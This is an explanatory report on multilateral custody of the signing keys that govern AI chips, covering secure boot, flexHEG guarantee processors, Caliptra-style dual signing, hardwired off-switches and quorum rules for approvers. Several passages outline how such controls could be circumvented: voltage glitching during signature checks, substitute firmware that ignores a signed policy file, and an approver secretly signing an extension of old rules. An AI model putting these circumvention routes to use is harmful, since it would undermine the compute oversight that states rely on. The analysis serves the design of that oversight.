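# Multilateral custody of the keys that govern AI chips

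## AI chips that obey signed rules, and the proposals to share the signing

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. Training a leading model takes a great many of these chips, and very few companies can make them, so people who want to govern AI often start with the chips. Governments already use export controls to restrict where advanced chips may go. Some researchers propose going further and building chips that enforce rules on their own use. Such a chip might, for instance, halt any training run above an agreed size unless the model had passed certain safety tests.

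The technology changes too fast for rules of this kind to stay fixed, so the chips would have to accept new rules after leaving the factory. To keep impostors out, they would accept only rules that carry a valid digital signature. Whoever can produce that signature governs every chip that checks for it. Multilateral custody means that several states, or an international body acting for them, hold this signing authority together, so that no government or company can change the rules alone. For AI chips, the idea exists in design papers, largely by the same four researchers. Any judgement of whether it could work has to rely on those papers and on other fields' experience with shared keys.

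### What a chip checks before it starts

A digital signature uses two linked numbers: a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. To sign a file, the holder of the private key computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the file changes, and then combines the hash with the private key. A device that receives the file computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

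Chip designers use this to protect firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads first and that controls how the hardware behaves. Engineers call the procedure secure boot:

1. The manufacturer writes a public key permanently into the chip.
2. When the power comes on, a small program that nobody can alter reads the firmware file from storage and computes its hash.
3. The program tests the signature attached to the file against the stored public key.
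4. If the test succeeds, the firmware runs. If it fails, the firmware does not load.

Many devices add rollback protection. They store a minimum version number in secure memory and will not load older firmware, so an owner cannot go back to an earlier, laxer version.

AI chips that obey signed rules rely on ordinary engineering. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip already on the market, has keys fused onto it at manufacture and a secure boot that verifies signed firmware, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of twenty mechanisms (Ansari, 2026). The manufacturer typically holds the private key, as it does for consumer devices.

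The check shows only that somebody with the private key approved the file. A signed update that halves the speed of chips in one country passes as easily as one that fixes a bug, and a thief's signature is identical to the rightful holder's. The chip's owner cannot substitute their own firmware. In this sense, the holder of the private key decides what the chip will do. A private key with this power over a chip's rules is called a governance key, and a signed file that changes the rules is called a policy update.

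An attacker can bypass the key by attacking the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can defend against this by repeating the important steps and comparing the results. Even so, the security a governance key provides is limited by the physical protection around the chips that check it.

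Sharing the signing authority requires little change to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe the procedure in about twenty lines of pseudocode. The chip stores a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and a number k. It hashes the update and checks the attached signatures, skipping any from unlisted signers and any repeats from the same signer. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. With five authorized states and k set at three, a file that carries two signatures from one state and one from another fails, because only two states have signed. The number that must sign, called the quorum, is written k of n (here, three of five). Different updates could need different quorums, perhaps a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a setting within a preset range.

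A signature check keeps out bad updates but cannot make a chip's owner install a good one. These designs therefore require chips to receive a licence at regular intervals. The licence is a signed message that names the oldest version of the rules a chip may still run, and a chip that goes too long without one stops working. It can arrive by any channel, even on a disk carried into a facility with no internet connection. Under this system, whoever holds the signing key can also switch chips off by withholding a signature, so who holds it matters much more to a state whose data centres depend on those chips.

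### FlexHEG: a referee inside the box

Most of the thinking about shared signing developed around one hardware design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest overview. It is the first of three linked reports that the British research funder ARIA commissioned. The design puts two things around an AI chip.

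One is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor that handles all data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the rest of the world. Ideally, its design is published. It can encrypt what leaves the chip, sign statements about what the chip has done and, if its firmware is set up to, block a computation. Suppose a developer wants to prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. Each guarantee processor counts the arithmetic operations its chip performs and attaches the tally to any result it sends to another chip. It keeps a separate figure for every contributing chip, because a single running total would count work twice whenever a result returned to a chip that had already handled it. At the end, the processors can sign a statement that the total is below the limit without revealing the total.

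The other part is a tamper-protected enclosure around both processors. Fine conductors run through its walls, and cutting or drilling into the walls changes the conductors' electrical properties. A battery powers the sensors when the main power is off. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the statements. It can optionally also blow many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

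A flexHEG device can be set up to verify compliance with a rule or to enforce it. A device set up for verification produces a trustworthy statement about past use. The owner can still withhold the statement, or break the rule and have the violation recorded, and other people then decide how to respond. A device set up for enforcement will not run the forbidden computation. Verification requires only that inspectors can tell afterwards whether someone opened the enclosure, because they can then discount the device's statements. Enforcement has to prevent future violations, so the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder gets through.

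Verifying and enforcing devices also differ in their need for a shared key. A verifying device's signed statement names the version of the rules it refers to, so the owner can choose whether to update. An enforcing device needs compulsory updates, so somebody must have the power to compel them. In the overview by Petrie and colleagues, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold that power.

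### From a memo to a treaty design

The idea of shared signing arose first, or at least early, for individual training runs. Ansari credits a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues with describing a scheme in which training starts only after every required party has signed. Signing the rules themselves is a broader power, used less often. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, proposes firmware that carries rules from a multilateral decision process, with regular broadcast updates and, as one option, multi-signature contracts. It requires that there be no workable way to bypass the check and still use the chip, and that the decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. It also expresses the hope that checking rules on the chip would remove any need for chip registries, location tracking or human inspectors.

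*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, proposed a mechanism for what the memo had described in a phrase. Every firmware update would need signatures from k of n authorized parties. Each update could also change the authorized parties and the number of signatures required for the next one. Chips that went without an update for a set period, such as three months, would stop working. To keep the signers from tightening the rules indefinitely, any chip could fall back on a permanently approved baseline, such as a simple cap on the number of chips working together.

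The interim report's list of unsolved research questions includes three about custody that the cryptography does not settle: what happens if someone steals or deletes a private key, how to recover from a faulty update, and what follows from letting the voters change who votes.

David Dalrymple, who devised the flexHEG concept and co-wrote the interim report, set out his own requirements in a talk on 8 February 2025. He wanted governments to be able to restrict which computations a chip would run, but only through policies they had disclosed, with no secret way to shut an owner down (Dalrymple, 2025, *flexHEG*). Three further requirements directly affect how anyone would keep the keys.

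He wanted the rules to be replaceable very quickly, "every 10 minutes maybe", so that the same channel could be used in an emergency. Later in the talk, he describes the processor routinely receiving authenticated rulesets at that interval, broadcast over a link that only carries data in. Signing every ten minutes means 144 signatures a day, compared with about four a year under the interim report's three-month schedule. Officials from several countries cannot meet that often. Each party would need a machine that signs automatically or would have to delegate limited authority in advance, and either option would weaken the human check that makes joint custody worth having. A compromise seems possible, with a fast channel for emergencies, within preset limits, and a slow one for everything else. The smaller quorum that Petrie and Aarne suggest for minor adjustments would fit this scheme.

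Dalrymple also asked for "a quorum to change the quorum". A regime could then start with one government, or a few, and add others later without a new generation of chips. This is attractive because waiting for every major power to agree before building anything would probably mean never building it. However, a quorum that can admit a member can also drop one, and a founding government that holds the only key can decide alone whether to share control, since nothing in the mathematics requires it to.

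The last and most ambitious of the three requirements is that an update should be able to rule out some later updates permanently. The key holders could then bind themselves, for example, never to restrict a certain kind of computing, which would give a state that joined late or lacked a veto a firmer assurance than a promise. Two months after the talk, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged this most likely infeasible in early versions of the hardware. It needs a formal language for writing rules, precise enough to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch", and a bottom layer of firmware that enforces those definitions and can never be updated, so any mistake in that layer would be permanent. They also raise a political doubt, which may be more serious, that those with the power to set the rules might decline to bind themselves.

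The same report is less optimistic than the memo on some points. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of the tamper protection would need to be backed by occasional physical inspections, because nobody could reasonably trust it to be flawless before it had been widely used. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and who owns them, so the registry would still be needed.

### Two kinds of agreement

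The third ARIA report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), compares two ways for states to use such chips.

Under a verification-based agreement, states fit their AI chips with flexHEG devices to prove to one another that they are following agreed norms. The hardware does not block violations. Instead, a state that stops complying, or stops proving that it complies, faces retaliation by other means, most likely that the other states stop complying too. Verification can also be useful without a treaty. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that it would let countries export AI chips more widely while guarding against theft and misuse.

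Under a ruleset-based agreement, all or most of the devices enforce a common set of rules and accept changes to it only if all or a large fraction of the participants sign them. The states or blocs whose signatures count are called approvers. Aarne and Petrie work out in an appendix how approvers might vote and how long each update should last, and the main text covers what the arrangement does for the parties.

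Shared signing mainly addresses two things that a single key holder could do to everyone else. The first is abuse. A government that alone controlled the rules could slow a rival's chips or stop licensing them. Ansari, writing about remote disablement in general, calls the main objection to it political, because concentrated authority gives one state a power over all the others that many would find unacceptable. If every change needs signatures from several states with opposed interests, a rule aimed at one of them should fail. A state has less protection if the others can reach the quorum without it.

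The other danger is sudden exit, in which a sole key holder signs an update that frees its own chips from the rules. Joint custody prevents this because no holder can change the rules alone. A state that can make its own chips could still leave by producing ordinary ones without flexHEG devices, but this takes time, and the others would have a chance to react. Enforced rules also still apply to a chip that smugglers have taken, or that a government has reported lost and moved to a secret data centre, whereas a verification scheme can no longer check a chip once its owner stops responding.

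However, shared signing makes one kind of failure worse. An approver could secretly find a flaw that lets it free its own chips from the rules in bulk, use it, and then refuse to sign any change to the rules. The veto power meant to protect each party would then keep the others bound. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many key states. Under a verification-based agreement, the other parties could lift their own restrictions the same day. Partly for this reason, and partly because of a simple game-theoretic model, Aarne and Petrie expect verification-based agreements to be more stable, provided that verification is enough to deal with the risks.

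Aarne and Petrie are two of the people who have worked most on joint custody, yet the kind of agreement they expect to last longer has less need for a shared governance key. Some need would remain, because somebody still has to sign the guarantee processor's firmware, and anyone who could slip in a false version could make the processor produce false statements. But much less is at stake in a single signature when the devices cannot stop anyone's work. The case for a shared ruleset is strongest where a violation could do irreparable harm before anyone could verify it and retaliate. When they wrote, Aarne and Petrie did not consider a decisive breakout within hours particularly plausible.

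Chips might also be unable to apply such rules. A device that monitors a search for software flaws cannot determine whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the rules ban the training of certain especially dangerous models and that states share verified test results for other powerful ones.

### How far the hardware had come by 2026

The August 2024 memo set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The early work produced some partial prototypes. The interim report mentions a proof of concept, then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne refer to a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail. Neither is close to a device that a suspicious government would trust.

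In April 2026 Ansari rated flexHEG-based verification as needing research and development, a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, which has no prototype at all, got the lowest grade, speculative. Ansari says it lacks an architecture for managing the keys, a procedure for when a signatory does not respond, a way to choose the signatories, and an estimate of the delay that approval would add. The lowest grade applies to approving individual runs. Shared signing of rule updates is technically easier, since the chips already check signatures and the approvers would sign far less often, at least on a three-month schedule, but the institutional gaps are much the same.

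The enclosure looks like the weakest part. Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, but for small cryptographic processors. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure's walls. In August 2024 Petrie and his co-authors thought it unclear whether a state could break into the best existing enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though the cost per device was hard to estimate. Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors do. If that is right, verification will be feasible well before binding rules are.

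The other constraint is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the components into new chips, and waiting for those chips to replace the old ones at the frontier, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer began. If work started at the end of 2026, it would finish between 2030 and 2034. In the meantime, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with few guarantees or none. Research on the politics has also lagged behind the engineering. Joint custody of keys involves both technical mechanisms and an institution to run them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a July survey of mechanisms for enforcing international AI agreements, separates the two, covers only the technical mechanisms, and leaves sovereignty aside.

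The quickest route would use chips that are already in data centres. Petrie and Aarne think that a firmware update or add-on parts could bring working systems into use in two to four years if integration went smoothly, after development costing $10 million to $100 million. But chips with secure boot load only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so a group of states that wanted to add its own public keys would first need the manufacturer to sign the update containing them.

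## Deciding what the chipmaker signs and what the international body signs

A chip with secure boot runs only firmware signed with an approved key, and today the chipmaker usually holds that key. States that want a share of this control must decide which files need their signature before they can usefully discuss how to vote on them. The two kinds that matter are firmware, which is the code that enforces the rules, and policy updates, which contain settings for that code. One such setting is the size of the largest training run the chip may join. An oversight body, meaning an international organization that administers the shared rules, could sign the firmware, the policy updates or both. It could also leave all the signing to the chipmaker and rely on a promise.

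| Division | Who signs firmware | Who signs policy updates | Can the chipmaker lift the rules without the body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole signing | Chipmaker | Chipmaker, as the body instructs | Yes |
| Split signing | Chipmaker | Oversight body | Yes |
| Dual signing | Chipmaker and body together, for any firmware that can affect enforcement | Oversight body | No |

Sole signing, in which only the chipmaker signs updates, needs no new hardware or source code review and could start with chips already in use. The international body decides on a rule, and a contract or law requires the chipmaker to issue it as a signed update. But the chipmaker is subject to the courts and ministries of its home country, and a government that can order it to sign an update effectively controls the governance key, which would leave the other states with a treaty but no custody of the key.

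Sole signing also means that a thief needs to steal only one key. Carmakers already face this risk. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes how a manufacturer's root key authorizes lesser keys, which sign the firmware for every car, so a thief who obtains a signing key can send malicious but validly signed firmware to a whole fleet.

### Why signing only the policy file fails

Split signing looks like the natural compromise, since the company keeps control of its product and the international body controls the rules. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, has a similar arrangement. In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, an early layer of boot code checks the next stage against the chip owner's key. The owner decides what runs in that next stage but relies on the earlier code to make the check.

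An oversight body would rely on the chipmaker's firmware in the same way, and the chipmaker can replace that firmware:

1. The body signs a policy file that forbids training runs above a certain size. The chip's firmware checks the signature and applies the limit.
2. The chipmaker writes new firmware that still reads the file and still checks the signature, but then carries on regardless of the limit.
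3. The chipmaker signs the new firmware.
4. At the next start, the chip's permanent boot program finds the chipmaker's signature valid and loads the firmware. It does not look for the body's signature, because nobody designed it to.
5. The policy file stays in place, correctly signed, and has no effect.

This can happen by accident. A programmer who changes the format of the policy file might cause the firmware to read an older file as empty, and so to apply no limit.

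The body could try to catch the switch afterwards by distrusting any chip whose signed statement lists firmware the body does not recognize. This might be enough under an agreement that only verifies compliance, but a chip meant to enforce binding rules would already have broken them by the time anyone read the statement. The body can also recognize good firmware only if somebody has examined it, which brings back the review that split signing was supposed to avoid.

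### Caliptra's two signatures

Dual signing closes the gap because the boot program loads the code only if both signatures are valid. The closest existing case is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, which is the small block inside a larger chip that starts first and checks what loads after it. Caliptra is designed for chips that include data-centre processors and AI accelerators, and engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the specification. The current version is 2.1, dated September 2025 in a roadmap from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group behind Caliptra.

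The rule in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is that the vendor must sign Caliptra's firmware and an owner must sign it too. The owner is typically a cloud company that wants to control which updates reach its machines. The permanent boot program makes about a dozen checks, and these are the ones that matter for custody:

1. It computes a hash of the list of vendor keys that came with the firmware, and compares it with a hash that the factory burned into the chip's fuses. If they differ, the chip does not start.
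2. It does the same for the owner's keys, if anyone has burned the owner's hash into the fuses.
3. It confirms that nobody has revoked the vendor key in use.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature and then the owner's.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses, and refuses anything older even if both signatures are valid.

While the owner's fuses are blank, the boot program takes the owner's key from the firmware file itself. Anybody can put their own key in the file and sign with it, so a valid second signature doesn't prove who made it. An oversight body that borrowed this design would have to get the hash of its keys into the fuses before the chip left the factory, and would want an inspector there to see it happen. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the approvers' public keys are also installed during assembly. Caliptra makes the result easy to check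 later, because its signed statements include the hash of the owner's keys and whether that hash is in the fuses.

Caliptra shows that chips can require two signatures on one file, and that large chipmakers will help write such a rule. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a treaty organization as the second signer, because an oversight body could hold up updates to everyone's machines, while a cloud company can hold up updates only to its own. The specification also provides for only one owner alongside the vendor, and cloud companies use that position to protect themselves. A governed chip would probably need a third signature, unless its buyers were willing to give up theirs.

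### Which firmware can affect enforcement?

The dual-signing rule covers "any firmware that can affect enforcement", which could be most of the firmware on an ordinary AI chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 small control processors. Some of these power a system processor with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Faulty or hostile code there could undo a limit enforced by another part of the chip. Using the chip's existing performance counters to measure training would have the same problem. Ansari notes that firmware can reach these counters and that they were designed for debugging.

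A chipmaker that could label each file as relevant or irrelevant could avoid the second signature by labeling a file irrelevant. It would be safer to base the rule on which processor the file is for. The factory would fix a list of the processors whose files need two signatures, and the boot program would apply the rule to any file meant for one of them.

A separate guarantee processor, as in the flexHEG design, would make that list very short. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so its checks need not depend on trusting what happens inside the chip. The chipmaker could keep signing the AI chip's firmware on its own, and the body would need to sign only for the guarantee processor. This divides the signing by component, as split signing divides it by file, and it works because the chipmaker's code can no longer switch off the enforcement. Aarne and Petrie go further and have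 the approvers sign all of the guarantee processor's firmware, treating a firmware update and a rule change as the same thing.

However, such a processor would take years to reach most chips. Ansari adds that it would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Until it exists, dual signing means reviewing a large amount of a company's private code.

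### How the body could know what it is signing

Firmware reaches the chip as machine code, which is very hard to read. To sign it responsibly, the body needs the source code, the text the programmers wrote. It then has to confirm that the source does nothing it should not, and that the file it is signing was compiled from that source.

The industry already has a procedure for reviewing source code. The Open Compute Project, a consortium that sets standards for data-centre hardware, introduced a review framework called S.A.F.E. in 2023. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes it from the point of view of NCC Group, a security firm that sells such reviews. The vendor hands over design documents, circuit schematics and access to its engineers. The reviewers work out who might attack the device and how, examine the firmware for weaknesses, report them, and test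 again after the vendor fixes them. For later releases, the vendor supplies the changes since the last reviewed version, and the reviewers concentrate on those.

An oversight body could use the same reviewers but would need different terms. A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result, and the short public report appears only if the vendor asks for it. To decide whether to sign firmware, the body would need the full findings every time and a standard the firmware must meet. A companion framework, S.O.L.I.D., may help with the standard. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a first version, from January 2026, that sets concrete security requirements for each type of device. Those requirements cover ordinary security, so someone would still have to write requirements for enforcing a treaty.

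The first review would be slow. NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra, a deliberately small design with open source code, in August and September of that year. Reviewing a complete set of firmware for an AI chip would surely take longer.

The body can use reproducible builds to check that the chipmaker's file came from the source it reviewed. Normally, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the date or a folder name. In a reproducible build, the chipmaker removes these variations and publishes the exact tools and settings, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The body compiles the reviewed source, computes the hash of the result, compares it with the hash of the chipmaker's file, and signs only if they match. Each approver can do this separately, with its own copy of the tools, in case someone has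 tampered with one of the copies.

Caliptra's firmware format already has fields for some of the necessary information, namely an identifier for the source version the vendor used and a hash of the finished code. The vendor supplies the identifier, so by itself it is only a claim, but others could check it with a reproducible build.

A matching hash does not show whether the source is harmless. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, both open to inspection. They suggest an international review in which the designers justify every choice, so that any choice without a good explanation stands out. They expect such a review to work better for firmware and chip logic than for physical defences, which are harder to verify.

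### An urgent patch on a Friday

Suppose a researcher tells a chipmaker on a Friday afternoon about a flaw that lets one cloud customer read another's data. The faulty code is in the same firmware file as the code that applies the policy limits. The engineers have a fix by noon on Saturday.

Under sole signing, the chipmaker signs the fix that afternoon, and cloud companies start installing it in the evening. The oversight body hears about it on Monday. If in their hurry the engineers turned off the part of the firmware that counts a chip's operations, the limits stop working, and the body finds out only if the chipmaker notices and tells it.

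Split signing gets the fix out just as quickly, since the body has no say over firmware. If chips need regular licences, the body could use them to make every chip install the fix. But it has not read the new firmware, so it could unknowingly force every chip to install a fix that breaks the code for applying the policy file.

Under dual signing, the chipmaker sends the international body the source code and a list of the changes on Saturday. Reviewers could compile the code and compare hashes the same day, and might read a small change by Sunday night. The approvers then have to sign, and if that means assembling officials from several countries, Wednesday would be fast. Almost all of the delay comes from the people reviewing and approving the change. Installation need not add much, because Caliptra can replace most of its own firmware without restarting the machine.

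The review may create a worse problem than delay. A fix shows an experienced reader where the flaw is, so sending it to reviewers from several governments would give their intelligence services several days to attack data centres that cannot yet get the patch.

An emergency exception that let the chipmaker alone sign any patch for, say, 14 days while the body caught up would undo the arrangement. Whoever controlled the chipmaker's key could sign firmware with no limits, use it for two weeks, and then declare another emergency.

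A narrower exception looks workable. The chipmaker could be allowed to sign a temporary setting by itself if the setting can turn off a vulnerable feature but cannot turn anything on or change the limits. In the Friday case, this setting might stop customers from sharing a chip until both parties had signed the full fix. The international body would need a small group of reviewers who were on call at weekends and had agreed to strict secrecy.

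Once both parties have signed the full fix, they would also want to raise the security version number so that no one can reload the flawed version. Caliptra guarantees room for only 64 such increases, and vendors are expected to use them sparingly. A body that required one every month could use them up in a little over five years.

### Keys that no update can change

Caliptra's fuses let the vendor list up to four keys of the ordinary type and revoke one that has leaked. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes making the key part of the circuit itself, so that no later update or factory setting can alter it.

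Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To top up the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever holds the private key. The key holder signs the number and returns the signature as a licence, which can't be used twice because it is tied to that number. The block checks the licence against its hardwired public key and adds to its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

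This gives an oversight body another way to deal with firmware it has not signed. The chipmaker's firmware can deliver licences to the blocks but cannot forge them. If the body learned that a chipmaker had released firmware that ignored the policy file, it could stop licensing the chips running that firmware. This remedy depends on the body finding out, and it is crude, because the blocks cannot detect what the chip is computing and can only let it run or stop it. Every chip also has to send out its random numbers, about 10 kilobytes at a time, which the operator of an isolated military data centre might well refuse.

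The permanence also creates risks for the body. A thief who copied the private key could license every chip built to accept it, and the body could not replace the public key in any of them. If someone destroyed all copies of the private key, the chips would stop for good. Petrie's precautions include encrypted backups in several places, a quorum of independent parties to use the key, and different keys for different batches of chips. He doesn't settle who should hold the keys, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities. A treaty would also face a timing problem, because the body would have to exist and create its key before the chipmaker finalized the circuit. With fuses, the body could wait to create its key until the chip was on the production line.

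### The objections

Chipmakers have good reasons to resist a second signature from the international body. Their customers would blame them for a break-in that happened while the body was deliberating. Reviewers from countries with competing companies would see their source code. Foreign buyers, some of whom already suspect a back door (as Chinese regulators do with Nvidia's chips), would have another reason to hesitate. The body could also delay a new product by refusing to sign, perhaps because a member wanted to protect its own chipmaker.

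A separate guarantee processor resolves most of these problems. Petrie and Aarne argue that its designers could publish everything about it without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets, and most urgent patches would then be to firmware that the chipmaker signs alone. Chipmakers already show their code to outside reviewers when large customers want it. The veto is a harder problem. A treaty could let the body refuse only if an update weakens enforcement, and set a deadline for its decision. But the chip will not start without the signature, whatever the reason for withholding it, so a chipmaker with a legitimate complaint would have to win its case before a tribunal while its product was held up.

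The oversight body would ask for dual signing of all firmware, because the policy file is useless if someone else can replace the code that reads it, and any firmware the body has not examined might be that replacement. But if a first review takes two months for something as small as Caliptra, a body responsible for all the firmware of every new chip would soon fall behind, and would then either delay security fixes or sign without reading. It would be better off examining one small processor thoroughly. A body that only verifies compliance could ask for even less, since it does not need to stop unfamiliar firmware from loading.

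Other critics would reject all three divisions because they think no outside authority should decide what a lawfully purchased computer may run, that somebody will eventually abuse or steal any such power, and that most of the people it affects would never have agreed to it. Aarne and Petrie reply that governments would adopt such a scheme only if they saw some AI as comparable in danger to nuclear technology. Such governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway, they argue, and signed rules on chips could make it more private, more open and less dependent on one country. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that governments would otherwise do little, or that the danger is exaggerated.

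Dual signing in particular has a better defence, because one company can already change the firmware on its customers' chips, and a second signature limits that power without letting the international body install anything by itself. But this holds only while the current firmware stays valid until it is replaced. Once firmware or licences expire, refusing to sign can switch chips off, which is a much larger power. The critics' case is therefore strongest against expiry dates and off-switches. A permanently approved baseline would make these less severe, but Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

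## Setting the voting rule: quorums, vetoes and expiry dates

A voting rule for AI chips has to settle both how many approvers must sign a change and what happens when too few do, because if talks fail, the current rules may expire and the chips may stop. With an ordinary treaty, the old text usually stays in force when talks fail.

### Everyone signs a change, and a majority keeps the chips running

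Aarne and Petrie propose a basic configuration with three parts:

- Every approver must sign a change to the rules.
- Each update expires after a period written into the update itself, for example three months.
- Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can sign a lifetime extension, which keeps the current rules valid for longer without changing them.

An example scheme has five approvers: two great powers, two middle-sized states and a bloc of smaller ones. Changing the rules requires all five signatures, while extending them past their expiry date requires three.

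Unanimity gives each approver the fullest protection against rules aimed at it, but the approver least worried about risk then limits how strict the rules can be. A larger group is more likely to include a government that is hardly worried, and it negotiates more slowly. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small group of major states or blocs.

The expiry date makes owners install new rules. Aarne and Petrie consider a gentler method, in which owners prove which version their chips are running and other states retaliate against anyone who falls behind, but they see two ways to cheat. If chips can return to an older version, an owner can prove that it has installed the new one, switch back, and break the new rules. If chips cannot go back, a state can wait until everyone else has updated, and is then the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid. An expiry date limits this advantage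 to the time left on the old version. Petrie and Aarne note that with three-month licences, an owner can still ignore an update for three months. The first versions might last only a month, because new firmware is likely to need patching, and later ones could last longer.

Owners might also evade expiry dates. Some chips would measure time by counting their own operating cycles, so the count would stop while a chip sat idle, and its owner could secretly save up usage for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy.

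Extensions are for times when talks fail. Without them, a single refusal would lock down every chip once the current update expired, so any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. Worse, an approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign.

Suppose the five adopt rules that expire on 31 March, and in February one of the great powers rejects a proposed new limit. Three of the others sign an extension to 30 June, the chips load it, and the old rules continue. They can extend the rules again in June, and keep doing so for years if necessary. If only two approvers are willing to sign, the chips lock down on 1 April, or perhaps only slow down, as in the licensing schemes Ansari describes, where expiry reduces a chip's performance.

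Keeping the old rules when approvers cannot agree probably favours the less cautious governments. Developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computing as algorithms and data improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point about the training limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A limit that approvers cannot agree to lower will permit more dangerous models each year. An approver could also block the repair of a security flaw, because firmware fixes need the same signatures as rule changes.

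### How many can impose a rule, and how many can block one

If k of n approvers must sign, any k of them can together impose a rule, and any n − k + 1 can block one. If only n − k refuse, the remaining k can still pass it. Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs n − k votes to block a rule by itself, which is one too few. For example, if four of five approvers must sign, one refusal still leaves enough signatures, so it takes two to block.

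If a rule needs the approval of k out of n approvers, then k of them can impose it and n − k + 1 can block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is six when there are five approvers. Raising k by one means that imposing a rule takes one more approver and blocking it takes one fewer, so no choice of k protects against both domination and deadlock.

For licences to operate a chip, the best threshold may be the lowest, k = 1. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that any one of several governments could sign. With five governments, all five would have to refuse before a chip lost its licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest this arrangement for licences aimed at particular users, since switching anyone off would require a consensus.

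### Signing two files at once

An extension changes nothing, so it is tempting to let a single approver sign one. Aarne and Petrie describe how an approver could abuse this:

1. New evidence of danger persuades all five approvers to sign a stricter update.
2. One of them secretly signs an extension of the old version too.
3. It loads the extension onto chips in some of its data centres, where it has not installed the new version.
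4. Those chips find a valid extension of the rules they are already running. Nothing on them shows that a newer version exists, so they continue under the old rules.

If one file needs k1 signatures and a conflicting file needs k2, the two files carry at least k1 + k2 signatures between them. Each of the n approvers can sign each file only once, so at least k1 + k2 − n of them must have signed both. When an extension needs one signature, that minimum is 5 + 1 − 5, or one approver. When an extension needs three, it is 5 + 3 − 5, so three approvers would have to deceive the other two.

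Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this fraud harder but makes it easier to hold the chips hostage by refusing. With five approvers and unanimous rule changes, the numbers are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who must sign twice to keep old rules alive in secret | Refusals that block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
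| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With five approvers, a threshold of three is the only one at which it takes at least three of them either to approve an improper request or to block a proper one. With an even number of approvers, no threshold makes the two equally hard. If there are four, any threshold lets two or fewer of them do one or the other.

Having only three approvers gives little protection. If changes need all three and extensions need two, then 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 approvers must sign both a change and an extension, and 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 can block an extension. Any two could therefore extend the old rules without the third, or threaten to let all the chips expire unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie point out this threat and add that some people would welcome it, because it might force a reluctant state to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

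The fraud also gets easier if rule changes need fewer than all the signatures. If a change needs four of the five approvers and an extension needs three, two approvers must sign both the new rules and an extension of the old ones. If both need three, only one approver must sign both. If a change needed three and an extension needed two, nobody would have to sign both. Three approvers could adopt new rules while the other two extended the old ones, all within their rights, and the world's chips would be split between the two sets of rules.

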